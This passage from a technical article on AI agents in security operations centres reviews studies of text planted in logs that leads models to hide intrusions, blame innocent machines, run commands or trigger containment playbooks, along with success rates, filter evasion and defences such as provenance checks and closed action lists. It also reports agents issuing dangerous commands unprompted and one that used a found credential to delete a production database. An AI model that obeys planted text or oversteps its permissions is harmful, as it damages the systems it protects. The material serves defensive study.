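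Planted text can also cause a defender's playbook to act against legitimate systems. In one of LevelBlue's demonstrations, a model attributed failed sign-ins to an uninvolved payroll workstation. LevelBlue presents this as a way to distract an analyst while the real attack continues. But an agent with permission to isolate machines might have taken the workstation off the network, and its request to do so would have looked ordinary.

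Taking tools and permissions away from the agent limits the damage from a hijacked playbook, but a read-only agent can still dismiss an intrusion as harmless. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima demonstrated both problems with an agent connected to Velociraptor, a tool for investigating compromised computers. Text planted on one computer led the agent to hide evidence, blame a legitimate Windows task, and run commands on other machines. Nakajima recommends giving the agent a restricted investigator role, which blocks the commands, but acknowledges that this role alone does not stop the agent from hiding evidence or blaming the wrong thing.

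### How planted text changed one model's judgement

Pandey and Bhujang tested how often planted text could make a model play down a real attack. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, to classify log entries, summarise them, and recommend responses. For each test condition they generated 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious, and added planted text only to the malicious ones.

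The planted text was of four kinds. A direct override is a command to the model to disregard its instructions, and a persona attack is written as if it came from someone in authority. Context manipulation copies the formatting around the log entry so that the attacker's words look like part of the system. An obfuscated attack disguises the instruction as encoded data.

Pandey and Bhujang combined each kind with four ways of presenting the logs, making 48 conditions. The first had no protection. The second marked the boundaries of each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The third added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the field markings but, instead of using the filter, restricted the model's answer to one of a few fixed labels or prewritten sentences.

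| Defence | Persona attacks on classification | Context manipulation in summaries | Average over all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Marked fields | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields and phrase filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

Direct overrides never changed a classification, and obfuscated attacks failed at every task. These failures lower the averages, but an attacker would use the attacks that work. Even with fixed answers, which had the lowest average, the best attack succeeded 33 percent of the time in classification, 38 percent in summaries and 20 percent in recommendations.

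Of the three tasks, making recommendations is the closest to choosing a playbook. When the model had no defence, persona attacks made it recommend taking no action on a real attack in 34 percent of cases, and context manipulation did so in 39 percent.

Fixed answers more than doubled the success of persona attacks on classification compared with marked fields alone. Pandey and Bhujang explain that the restriction applies after the model has read the false claim of authority. The model can still choose the wrong label, even if the restriction stops it from writing a reassuring paragraph. The researchers didn't test the phrase filter and fixed answers together, an obvious combination to try. The margin of error on the main figures is 7 to 9 percentage points, so small differences between the defences may be due to chance.

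Summaries were the easiest task to attack, and the failures were hard to spot. Under context manipulation with no defence, the model usually left out the attack or played it down, and almost never explicitly labelled the event benign. A monitoring program that searched the summaries for a "benign" verdict would have missed nearly all of these cases.

The study shows that pasting raw logs into a prompt can go badly wrong, and that simple defences can leave much of the problem unsolved. It doesn't show how often a current model would fail, because it tested a small, old model with no tools on synthetic logs. Its results are also good evidence against applying one model's rates to another. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, which was based on earlier research, predicted that direct overrides would succeed in 92 percent of undefended classifications, but the real figure was zero. A SOC that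 used the 68 percent figure to predict a newer model's behaviour could be just as wrong, in either direction.

### Stronger models with tools

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models that could read cloud logs and propose commands. The logs contained 32 planted instructions disguised as error messages, repair notes and similar material. Shah ran each model on every instruction five times, for a total of 160 trials per model. The test system intercepted the commands, so none of them ran.

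When the prompt described the agent as able to investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command verbatim in 86.2 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8 percent, and GPT-4o in 52.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued it, which is much better than one might expect from the older model's record in *Poisoning the Watchtower*.

But Sonnet 4.6 issued some other dangerous command in 19.4 percent of trials. It issued none in 50 trials on harmless logs, which had no planted text, so the planted text probably influenced it even though it didn't obey the instructions. The comparison is loose because the harmless logs covered different incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (18 percent) as on logs with planted text (15.6 percent), so some of this overstepping may happen without an attacker. All these figures are approximate because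 Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns that he had not validated.

Models did not always resist the attacks they recognised. Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 71.9 percent of trials but still issued a dangerous command in nearly a fifth of all trials. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed a suspicious web address in a planted command, removed the address, and issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting.

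A plain instruction not to carry out fixes brought verbatim obedience below 2 percent for seven of the eight models, although Llama's rate was still 30 percent of trials. A SOC can give that instruction to an agent that only investigates, but not to one whose job is containment.

Other studies have found very different attack success rates. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, used a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial, and found that attacks on three production models succeeded 83.4 percent of the time on average. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports that attacks on five open models summarising security logs succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1 percent). The difference probably comes from the models, the prompts and what each study counted as a success. Neither figure would be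 a sensible default for a company's risk assessment.

Nakajima found that the prompt can strongly affect whether an attack meant to hide evidence succeeds. He ran 800 trials, 50 for each combination of four models and four prompts. With the most formal prompt, which required a strict output format, the attack never worked on three of the models and worked 12 percent of the time on the fourth, gpt-oss-120B. With looser prompts, success rates reached 100 percent for Qwen3-235B. An attacker may therefore find it easier to deceive a hurried analyst who asks the agent to "take a quick look" than one who uses the approved template.

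Nakajima credits the strict format and fixed objectives. That may be right, but the formal prompt also told the model which signs of an attack to look for, and its sample answer described a suspicious finding. A model that tended to copy the sample would seem to resist attempts to hide evidence, even if it also raised false alarms on clean machines. Pandey and Bhujang found that many attacks still succeeded with fixed answers, so a SOC shouldn't rely on the format alone.

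### Filters between the logs and the model

Several companies sell filters that scan text for prompt injection before a model reads it. Shah tested three of them on his 32 planted instructions. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI each caught one, and Google's Model Armor caught none. The filters recognised the same instructions when Shah presented them without the surrounding log. He concludes that timestamps, service names and other log formatting hide a planted command from the filters by making it look like routine operational text.

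Gazani and colleagues built a two-layer defence specifically for a SOC. In the first layer, the SIEM uses fixed patterns to look for known injection phrases, encoded text and excessive length, then cuts or masks what it finds. In the second, a set of checks called NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to check whether the incoming alert contains an attack. After the main model answers, the guardrails check whether its response is well formed and uses an approved action. The approved actions are blocking an address, deleting a file, stopping a process, and doing nothing.

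They tested the design with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and 20 planted instructions. The first layer caught 3 and the second caught 18. One of the two that the second layer missed tried to make the agent misuse its tools. The second layer's 90 percent detection rate is good for a prototype, but with only 20 attacks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. The test also didn't measure how many harmless alerts the guardrails would block.

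The design has two gaps that a larger test would not close. The guardrails rely on a language model reading the attacker's text, so an attacker can deceive them in the same way as the model they protect. The output check, as Gazani and colleagues describe it, covers the action and the format but not whether the target makes sense, so a well-formed request to block the company's own mail server would satisfy every listed condition.

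The system examines each alert separately, and Gazani and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss attacks that build up over several steps. Karanjai and colleagues tested a related attack that split planted text across several log entries so that no single entry looked suspicious to a filter. The model combined the pieces when it read the entries, and the attack succeeded 76.4 percent of the time.

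Karanjai and colleagues also combined input filtering, stricter prompts and output checks, which reduced successful attacks by 90.4 percent and left a success rate of 8.4 percent. A defense that is good enough to stop an attacker from hiding a break-in may still be far too weak to stop him from triggering a playbook against a legitimate machine. To hide a break-in that leaves traces in ten alerts, he may have to deceive the model ten times. To trigger the playbook, he has to succeed only once, and he can try as often as he likes. If each attempt had an independent 8.4 percent chance of success, 50 attempts would give him about a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists a text once will often resist it again, and a SOC might notice the first few.

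### A hijacked firewall and a rule about arguments

Most research on planted text in a SOC examines only the model's answer. Xuan Dong Nguyen instead tested a deployed detection and response system in which a model read the logs and its decisions went to a firewall without human approval. Nguyen calls the attack "actuator hijacking" because the attacker takes control of the part of the system that acts. The attacker doesn't need access to the SOC, only the ability to cause activity on a monitored machine.

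Nguyen ran eight attack scenarios in four categories. Without a defence, the attacker hijacked the system in three scenarios. In one, the system blocked its own network gateway, the device that connects a network to the outside world, which had the same effect as a denial-of-service attack. With the full defence, none of the eight attacks led to a hijacked action.

Eight scenarios on one model and one deployment are very little evidence, as Nguyen acknowledges. If the defence made no difference and three of the sixteen runs were going to fail anyway, there would be a one-in-ten chance that all three were undefended. Nguyen published the defence but responsibly withheld attack details that could help an attacker, which makes the result harder for others to check. The way the defence works is a better reason to take it seriously than this result.

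The defence is a provenance check, which verifies where an action's arguments came from. Arguments are the values that specify what a tool acts on, such as an address to block or an account to disable. Under Nguyen's rule, every argument of a privileged action must come from a trusted field that the system has parsed and labelled with its origin. An argument may never come from the model's free text, because the attacker's words may have influenced that text.

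Suppose an attacker at 203.0.113.50 makes 40 failed sign-in attempts and plants text in the log to make the model block the company's gateway, 192.0.2.1. Before the model sees the log entry, ordinary code splits it into fields and labels each one.

| Field | Value | Where it came from | Can it be a target for blocking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | 203.0.113.50 | The server, from the network connection | Yes |
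| Attempted user name | Text typed by the visitor | The attacker | No |
| Failed attempts | 40 | The SIEM's own count | No |

Text planted in the alert causes the model to call the firewall tool to block 192.0.2.1. A gate outside the model holds the call and looks for that address in the fields that can supply a target. Those fields contain only 203.0.113.50, so the gate refuses the call. It would have allowed a call to block 203.0.113.50. The check doesn't depend on recognising the planted text or on how persuasive that text is.

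A company could make the rule stricter by not letting the model supply addresses. The model would output a request to block "the source address of this alert", and ordinary code would look up the address. This is similar to having the model only pick a playbook from a menu while ordinary code fills in the target.

The gate has to be ordinary code, because showing the model the labels and telling it not to trust certain fields leaves the decision with the component the attacker is trying to deceive. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) rejects this design. It cites research in which attackers who adapted to defences inside the prompt succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in twelve settings. Those attacks were jailbreaks, which try to get past a model's safety training, so the paper treats them as supporting evidence rather than proof. In the paper's own small test, a warning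 placed in the OpenClaw agent's context did not by itself prevent an attack.

### Where provenance checks fail

A provenance check applies to actions, so it can't help when planted text leads the model to do nothing. It also does little to show whether an action suits the incident. If an alert names a real laptop with a minor fault, the model could isolate the laptop and still pass the check.

The labels must be reliable. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) tested a related defence that hides high-risk tools from an agent unless the system has a record authorising their use. In 240 adversarial trials, planted instructions never succeeded while that record was intact. When the planted text could forge the authorisation, the success rate rose to 25 percent. In a SOC, the weak point may be the code that splits log entries into fields. Nakajima's attacks made his agent misread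 where one piece of structured data ended and the next began. If a parser made the same mistake, it could put the attacker's text in a trusted field.

Matching values is also harder than the gateway example suggests. *AGATE* (2026), which tested another provenance-based defence on 153 records of attack chains, found that rewritten parameters and the reuse of legitimate content caused difficulties. Both would come up in a SOC. An alert may give a network address when the EDR system needs a device name. The agent then has to look up the name, which a strict gate would refuse because it isn't in the alert. The company can allow names returned by a trusted lookup, but must then check that the agent looked up the right address. Reuse is a problem if the gate accepts any value from any trusted field. The gateway's address probably appears in thousands of genuine log entries, so the gate must tie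 the argument to a particular field of a particular alert.

The hardest case is a trusted field that correctly records a value the attacker chose. Suppose an attacker knows the finance director's user name and deliberately enters the wrong password 40 times. The identity system matches the name to a real account and records it in a trusted field. The agent concludes that someone is attacking the account and asks to disable it. The gate confirms that the name came from the trusted field, and the playbook locks the director out, even though the attacker planted no text. Blocking an IP address can cause the same problem, because the attacker may be on a network that shares the address with the company's customers.

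If the company treats the account name as untrusted, the agent can no longer protect an account that is really under attack. The company needs another way to decide whether an action is acceptable, such as a closed list of permitted actions or an approval gate for senior staff. Agent-Lock, a design by Samuel Addington of California State University Long Beach, cleans untrusted log fields and then checks the proposed action against the organisation's records of its machines, identities and approved changes. Those records could show that the account belongs to the finance director, and an attacker can't change them through failed sign-ins.

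## Listing everything the AI can set off

A company needs to know what each of an agent's actions sets off before it can sensibly decide what the agent may do. Someone has to read the playbooks to find out, because their names are a poor guide. A playbook called "compromised mailbox" might only reset one password, or it might also cut a laptop off the network and delete mail across the company.

### How to build the inventory

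The inventory should describe the live system, because design documents leave out whatever people added later. It takes four steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call, with all of the tool's functions and inputs. Take the list from the configuration that the model actually receives.
2. For each tool that can start a playbook, list every playbook it can start. If the tool accepts any playbook's name as an input, include every playbook that its credential can run, even those that the agent's instructions never mention.
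3. Open each playbook and write down every step on every branch, including the rarely used ones. If a step starts another playbook or a script, open that too, and continue until nothing new turns up.
4. For each step, record the identity it runs under, what that identity may do, and where the step gets its target.

Recording identities can take a while because the steps of one playbook may run under several. According to Microsoft's documentation for Sentinel, its SIEM, the connector that links a playbook to Sentinel can act as any identity with the necessary permissions. That identity can be the account of whoever signed in to set up the connection, although Microsoft recommends a registered application because its permissions are easier to control. If an engineer built a playbook with her own administrator account, its steps may have far more power than anyone intended.

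An entry in the inventory might record that the "compromised mailbox" playbook isolates a laptop, that this step uses a service account with permission to isolate any machine, and that the agent supplies the machine's name. The entry shows that a playbook meant for laptops could take a server offline.

### How permissions add up

The permission to call "run playbook" looks modest. The agent may have no right to disable an account or isolate a machine, but it can start a playbook whose service accounts have both rights. Its real authority is therefore the union of the permissions of all the playbooks it can start, including any that those playbooks start in turn, plus the permissions of its other tools. If D is the set of permissions of the other tools, R is the set of playbooks the agent can reach, and perm(p) is the set of permissions that the steps of playbook p run with, then

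authority = D ∪ ⋃ perm(p), for every p in R

This is an upper limit, because a fixed playbook that only isolates machines won't delete their records, even if its service account could. But the agent may be able to use more of the account's permissions if it can edit the playbook or pass free text into one of the playbook's scripts. The inventory should therefore record what each step does and what the identity it runs under could do.

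Sentinel shows how quickly the set of playbooks an agent can trigger can grow. It runs playbooks through a special service account, which needs permission on the resource group that contains them. Once the account has that permission, Microsoft explains, "any automation rule can run any playbook in that resource group." Suppose an agent can create automation rules, and the group holds three playbooks that the agent needs and nine that it doesn't. The agent can trigger all twelve. If a colleague later adds a thirteenth, the agent can trigger that one too, although nobody has changed the agent's own permissions.

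An agent's role name may not reveal everything it can set off. Microsoft's table of example tasks shows that a Sentinel Contributor can't run playbooks, but its page on running playbooks shows that the same role can attach one to an automation rule. An agent with that role might be unable to start a playbook directly but able to write a rule that starts it.

### One call to a compromised-mailbox playbook

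This example and the figures in the table are invented. An agent decides that someone has stolen an accountant's password and used her mailbox to send colleagues a phishing message that links to a site on the attacker's domain. The agent makes one call, to the "compromised mailbox" playbook, which carries out five steps.

| Step | Who is affected | Can the company undo it? | Time to undo | Evidence it destroys |
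|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke sessions | The accountant, on all her devices | She can sign in again once her account works | Minutes | The intruder's live session, which the SOC could have watched |
| Disable the account | The accountant | Yes | 5 minutes, after a wait of up to 7 hours for the morning shift | None directly |
| Isolate the laptop | The accountant | Yes, if the laptop can reach the EDR system | 15 minutes | Any live connections between malware and the attacker |
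| Delete the message from every mailbox | The 60 people who received it | Only if the mail system keeps deleted messages | 2 hours, or never | The message and its link, unless the playbook saves a copy |
| Block the domain | Everyone in the company | Yes, but senders have to resend rejected mail | 30 minutes, plus the resending | The content of later messages from that domain |

The steps also affect one another. With her account disabled and her laptop isolated, the accountant can't email the help desk to report the mistake. She can't start a new session until someone re-enables her account, so a script must reverse the steps in an order that works.

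A block is easy to remove, but it can be forgotten and left in place. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes how defensive measures that were no longer needed began blocking legitimate users on its platform. The inventory should therefore record whether each block expires automatically.

### The same playbook with the wrong target

Now suppose the agent gives the playbook a service account that the company's ordering, warehouse and invoicing software all use. The agent also gives the playbook a domain to block, taken from a message that an attacker sent through a business partner's hijacked mailbox. The playbook runs the same five steps.

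| Step | Intended target | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke sessions | The accountant has to sign in again | Three systems lose their connections, and one needs a manual restart |
| Disable the account | One person can't work | Orders, deliveries and invoices stop, and staff need a day to rerun the failed jobs |
| Isolate the machine | One laptop goes offline | The server that runs all three systems goes offline |
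| Delete the message | 60 people lose a phishing message | If the playbook searches by sender, it also deletes the partner's genuine messages |
| Block the domain | Nobody misses the attacker's messages | The partner's orders bounce until somebody notices |

Re-enabling the service account takes five minutes, but the business needs a day to recover. The inventory should record recovery time as well as the time needed to reverse the step. It should also list each kind of target separately, because the consequences of "disable account" vary widely with the type of account.

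Cloudflare (2025), which runs a large internet platform, describes a mistake of this kind made by a person. An employee handling a report about a phishing site on R2, the company's storage service, disabled the gateway through which all customers reach R2 instead of just the site. The service was down for 59 minutes. Engineers found the cause at 08:42, but the tool for re-enabling the gateway relied on R2. A team with lower-level access had to intervene, and service recovered at 09:13. The outage also destroyed evidence, because some log delivery jobs lost up to 13.6 percent of their data.

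### Grading the actions

Once the tables are filled in, the company can grade each combination of action and target. The scale below is one way to do it, and the boundaries would depend on the company.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | One person or machine | One team | A whole site or more |
| Reversibility | Full recovery within minutes | Recovery takes hours or needs another team | Full recovery is impossible or takes days |
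| Business importance of the target | Work can wait | One department depends on it | Sign-in, payroll or production depends on it |
| Loss of evidence | None that matters | Copies exist elsewhere | The only copy is lost |

An action's overall grade should be the worst of its individual grades, not their average. Permanently deleting the only copy of a phishing message may affect few people and interrupt no business, so an average would make it look fairly harmless, even though investigators can't get the message back. A playbook should likewise get the grade of its worst step. Saving a copy of the message before deleting it would remove one reason for a high grade.

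Isolating one laptop may be a low-grade action, but isolating 200 in an hour closes an office. The company should therefore grade each action both for a single run and for the most runs the agent could complete before somebody notices.

These grades measure the harm an action would do if it were wrong. When the company decides which actions need a person's approval, it also has to consider how likely the agent is to be right.

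### How AgentSOC ranks containment options

Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, propose a system that weighs the benefit of an action against its cost to the business. A language model suggests several explanations for an alert, and ordinary code checks whether each is possible on a map of the company's network and privileges. The system then ranks the available actions by

score = (α × containment) − (β × business impact)

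The company sets the weights α and β according to how much risk it will accept. A separate policy check compares the resulting plan with limits on business impact, operational dependencies and compliance requirements. Plans with a high projected impact go to an analyst, and lower-risk plans can run without one.

In Roy and Singh's test case, an attacker uses a finance analyst's stolen credentials to move from a workstation towards a database server. The system ranks three actions, with α set to 0.7 and β to 0.3.

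| Action | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Monitor events | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

Isolating the workstation is a sensible choice here, but the same weights would also favor isolating a more important machine. If isolation had a business impact of 1, which appears to be the top of the scale, it would still score 0.344, more than three times the score for monitoring. With both weights at 0.5, monitoring would score higher, at 0.075 against −0.04 for isolation. With Roy and Singh's weights, the policy check would therefore have to catch a plan to isolate a critical server.

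The score also has no term for reversibility or loss of evidence. Two actions with the same containment and impact would tie even if the company could undo only one of them. The score also leaves out the chance of a false alarm. One of the model's explanations was a harmless misconfiguration, with a confidence of 0.21, but the system discarded it before scoring because its records showed no service or task associated with the user. If those records had been out of date, the system might have discarded the correct explanation.

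Roy and Singh built a small proof of concept using 5,000 authentication events from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an artificial network of 50 nodes, and GPT-4 to suggest explanations. The paper presents a single test case, and the actions were dry runs, so nothing was isolated. The business impact figures came from simplified rules. The full cycle took about half a second, fast enough for a security operations center, but Roy and Singh don't compare the system's choices with those of analysts or measure how often it would contain the wrong target.

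### Playbooks that trigger each other

Reading every playbook shows which ones call others directly, but a playbook can also start another indirectly. For example, one playbook might raise an incident's severity to "high", and a separate automation rule might start a second playbook whenever that happens. Neither playbook refers to the other. If the second playbook performs containment, an agent whose only tool edits incidents could trigger containment by raising the severity.

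To find these links, the team can draw a diagram with an arrow from playbook A to playbook B if A calls B or changes something that triggers B. The team can add arrows for the agent's own tools in the same way. The inventory should include every playbook that can be reached by following arrows from the agent.

If the arrows lead back to where they started, a response may be able to trigger itself. The link is often an alert, as when the disabled backup account's failed sign-ins looked like a spreading attack. Suppose each containment action leads to r more on average. One action then becomes about two in total if r is 0.5, but 63 after five more rounds if r is 2. A person starting each playbook by hand would probably notice the pattern, but an agent that handles each alert separately may not.

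Part of such a loop locked people out of Microsoft accounts in April 2025. Microsoft had mistakenly logged some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, and it invalidated the tokens as a precaution. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) quotes a company statement that this inadvertently generated alerts that users' credentials might have been compromised. The site's author found his own account blocked because of "leaked credentials" and had to reset his password. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports mass lockouts across various organisations. The loop seems to have stopped after the false alerts led to accounts being blocked, but it might have continued if the blocks had caused more alerts.

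### Access and assumptions that an inventory can miss

An inventory based on last month's tool calls would miss all unused connectors, which OWASP counts as excessive functionality.

An agent may also find access that nobody gave it. The coding agent that erased PocketOS's database in 2026 used an overly permissive credential it had found in an unrelated file, according to Vallas in *Containing AI agents of chaos*. Vallas works for Goldilock Secure, a security company with an interest in such warnings. The deletion took nine seconds and the systems were down for more than 30 hours, according to the founder's account in IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026). A list of approved tools would not have included that credential. SOC agents also read scripts, configuration files and logs, so the team should search those for passwords and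 keys.

Other gaps come from playbooks written for a person to start. The author may have left out a check for shared accounts because any analyst would recognise one. A comment may tell the analyst to phone the user first, but software skips comments. An empty target field may mean "all machines", which a person would probably notice before running the playbook. Cloudflare's outage suggests that even people need these checks built in, and the company has since added code that blocks its staff from disabling services in internal accounts.

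Permissions don't necessarily make up for the loss of an analyst's judgement. Microsoft explains that even when an analyst manually runs a playbook on a Sentinel incident, the playbook runs through the service account. If the company relied on the analyst's judgement to keep a powerful playbook safe, it loses that protection when an agent can start the playbook. For each playbook, the team should ask what the person who used to start it would have checked.

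The inventory also goes out of date. In IOActive's *Getting Your SOC SOARing Despite AI* (2024), Gunter Ollmann warns that playbooks become stale as systems and connectors change, and that teams often write a new playbook because the old one is too hard to find and maintain. He says the SOCs most satisfied with their tools maintain fewer than a dozen playbooks. He bases this on his own experience and gives no data, but a dozen playbooks are easier to list and recheck than several hundred.

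### Outages caused by automated security responses

No well-documented outage seems to have begun with an AI agent starting a security response playbook. This absence is weak evidence that such outages are rare, because companies seldom report internal outages. The best public cases involve conventional automation, such as the Microsoft account lockouts.

Another example is the outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud on 30 July 2024. It began with a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a service with traffic from many machines, and Azure's defences activated automatically. Microsoft initially said that an error in those defences "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it" (quoted in The Stack, 2024). Some customers had trouble connecting for about eight hours. *DDoS cyberattack affects several Microsoft services* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity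 institute, INCIBE, lists the Azure portal and log search alerts among the affected services. Responders may need both during an incident.

*Microsoft: DDoS defense error amplified attack on Azure, leading to outage* (Help Net Security, 2024) reports details that Microsoft gave later. The protection service had mitigated the attack, but Azure then had trouble returning to normal. A local power outage prevented one European site from updating its network routes, so traffic within Europe continued to pass through the protection service.

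## Narrowing the AI's tools and credentials

An inventory will probably turn up access that the agent doesn't need, and the company can take that away first. OWASP lists controls that prevent excessive agency, and a builder can apply most of them in this order:

1. Remove tools that the job doesn't need.
2. Replace open-ended tools with single-purpose ones.
3. Cut each tool's permissions in the system it connects to.
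4. Carry out each request under the identity of the person who made it.
5. Have the target system authorise every request itself.

Removing unneeded tools before restricting credentials saves work, because nobody has to restrict the credentials of a removed tool. OWASP also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions. It lists monitoring and rate limits separately, because they reduce the damage without preventing the vulnerability.

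### Fewer and smaller tools

Suppose the agent that handles stolen passwords starts with four tools that an engineer installed in a hurry.

| Original tool | What else it can do | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Full connector for the identity system | Delete users and reset anyone's password | Read one account's recent sign-ins |
| Shell, for looking up domain names | Run any command | Look up one domain name |
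| "Run playbook", which accepts any name | Start all twelve playbooks | Start the stolen-password playbook |
| Email connector from an abandoned trial | Send mail as the SOC | None |

Li and colleagues found that models tend to choose a broader tool when it needs fewer inputs. The replacements also address this, because the broader tool is no longer available. However, hiding a tool from the model does little if the service behind it still accepts the agent's credential, because an agent that still has shell access could send the same request directly.

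The credentials each tool uses should also be limited to what its task requires. OWASP gives the example of a shopping assistant that only needs to read a table of products, so the database should block it from reading other tables or changing records. In a SOC, the tool that reads sign-ins should have a read-only service account. The containment tool should have a separate account, which might be able to disable ordinary staff accounts but not those used by administrators or other software. The accounts that the playbook's own steps use should be limited in the same way, or the agent can still use their permissions by starting the playbook.

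### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the party it acts for and can be tricked into using that authority on the party's behalf. A shared service account makes this easy. For example, a junior analyst who may disable accounts only in the Lyon office might ask the agent to disable the finance director's account in Paris. The agent's tool signs in to the identity system with a service account that can disable any account. The request doesn't identify the analyst, so the identity system checks only the service account's permissions and disables the director's account. Its log also records only the service account.

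OWASP recommends carrying out the action in the context of the specific user. It suggests OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a system without handing over a password. The request is then tied to the Lyon analyst, so the identity system can refuse it.

The agent shouldn't get everything the user can do, though. A senior administrator's full authority is far more than most tasks need, so a sensible limit is

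effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

For example, an administrator can read, disable and delete accounts, while the agent can only read and disable them. If she asks it to check a sign-in, the agent should have only read access for that task, because it doesn't need to disable anything.

Delegated identity doesn't stop an agent from following instructions planted in the data it reads. An attacker with no permissions can write an instruction into a log, and if the agent follows it while working for a senior analyst, the identity system treats the resulting request as a valid one from her. Narrowing the task's permissions limits what the attacker can do with her authority.

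The target system should make the final decision on whether to allow a request, because not every request comes through the agent's tool. A check in the identity system, for example, also covers requests made by a script or with a leaked credential, which a check inside the tool would miss. OWASP calls for complete mediation, which means checking every request against policy rather than trusting a connection after the first check.

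Some products may not offer fine enough permissions. If an EDR system lets an account isolate either every machine or none, the company can put a small service in front of it to hold the powerful credential and pass on only acceptable requests. That service is then a deputy too, so it has to verify who sent each request.

### When an alert starts the agent

An agent started by an event rather than a person may have no user to act for. OWASP's *Supported hooks* describes the messages that an agent platform can send to an outside policy check. Its example of a message from a person includes the user's identifier, email address and organisation, while the example for an agent started by an incoming email identifies the agent, the session and the event, but no user.

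It is better to give the agent its own identity for each job than to have it use someone else's. Each identity should have a named person responsible for it and fewer permissions than an analyst on duty would have. The accountant's identity would be a poor choice because she didn't ask for anything and a thief may be using her account. The engineer who built the connection may have administrator rights that the job doesn't need.

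The company can narrow this identity further by tying it to the alert. For example, when the agent asks to isolate laptop LT-0412, a service checks that the alert is genuine, still open and about that laptop. The service then issues a credential that can isolate only LT-0412 and expires after five minutes. Even if text planted in the alert misleads the agent, the credential can't be used to isolate the payroll server. An attacker could still trigger a genuine alert about a machine he wants taken offline, so the service should also exclude machines too important for the agent to isolate alone. For those, the agent can prepare a request and wait for an analyst to authorise it under her own identity.

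Standards work on short-lived credentials of this sort is still under way. The Agent Control Standard, an open specification launched in May 2026, has a workstream on agent identity, temporary credentials and access granted only when needed.

### A closed list of actions

Even a well-restricted tool can be dangerous if the model writes the command that the tool runs. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, derived from the open-source security platform Wazuh, in which ordinary code on a central server builds the command instead. The model reads an incident and can request an action, with arguments, only from a closed list: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a custom script from a template.

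Suppose the model asks to block an attacker's address. These two records are invented, and the code adds the result and the reason.

```json
{
  "alert": "A-48213",
  "action": "block_ip",
  "arguments": {"address": "203.0.113.50"},
  "result": "permitted"
}
```

```json
{
  "alert": "A-48214",
  "action": "block_ip",
  "arguments": {"address": "203.0.113.50; stop backup"},
  "result": "refused",
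  "reason": "not a valid IP address"
}
```

For the first request, the server's code does the following:

1. It looks for `block_ip` in the closed list.
2. It compares the argument with a strict pattern for IP addresses.
3. It picks the command template for the machine's operating system and inserts the address.
4. It checks that the finished command uses an approved program and contains no characters that a shell treats specially, such as a semicolon that starts a second command.

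A small program on the target machine then runs the command. The second request fails at step 2. If the server had pasted the argument into a shell command without checking it, the machine might have blocked the address and then tried to stop the backup.

The design lets an attacker influence only the choice of action and the value of its argument, but both still matter a good deal. If planted text changes the address to that of the company's own gateway, the request passes all four steps, just as it would have passed Gazani and colleagues' output check. A format check alone can't block attacks that aim the system at a harmless machine, although Koutidis and colleagues credit the argument validator with doing so. The company also needs a list of protected addresses or a provenance check like Nguyen's.

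The paper's most prominent result is that a separate filter for planted text raised detection from 25.0 to 94.5 percent of 200 adversarial inputs, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines. The filter also raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The adversarial inputs came from general jailbreak collections and were formatted as log entries, so they provide little evidence about attempts to redirect a playbook. The test did not measure how well the closed list works.

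The closed list had a smaller test, in which three simulated attacks produced 54 alerts and a 14-billion-parameter open model requested 41 actions.

| Simulated attack | What the model requested | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 blocks of the attacker's address | Correct |
| Malicious remote shell | 1 request to kill a process | Right action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 4 blocks of the attacker's address | The account stays active |

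Koutidis and colleagues count both kinds of failure as contained. The validator would have rejected the request to kill a process because the target had the wrong format, but the number of some other running process would have had the right format. The four address blocks were on the closed list, so they would have passed, but the attacker could have signed in again from a different address. The system held all 41 requests for manual approval and ran none of them. Since every alert came from an attack, the test also can't show how often the model would contain a legitimate user or machine.

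### Manifests and typed reports in PocketAgents

A closed list can also differ from one agent to the next. In *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026), each agent consists of three files: a prompt, a description of the local network, and a manifest. The manifest specifies which alerts start the agent, which actions it may request, what its report must contain, and how much data it may read. A reviewer can see what an agent is allowed to do by reading its manifest, without reading the code that all the agents share.

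The agent investigates with read-only queries, then writes a structured report. Ordinary code changes the network only after checking that the report has the required fields, that each field has the right type of value, and that the manifest allows the requested action. Analysis written in prose never triggers an action, however convincing it is.

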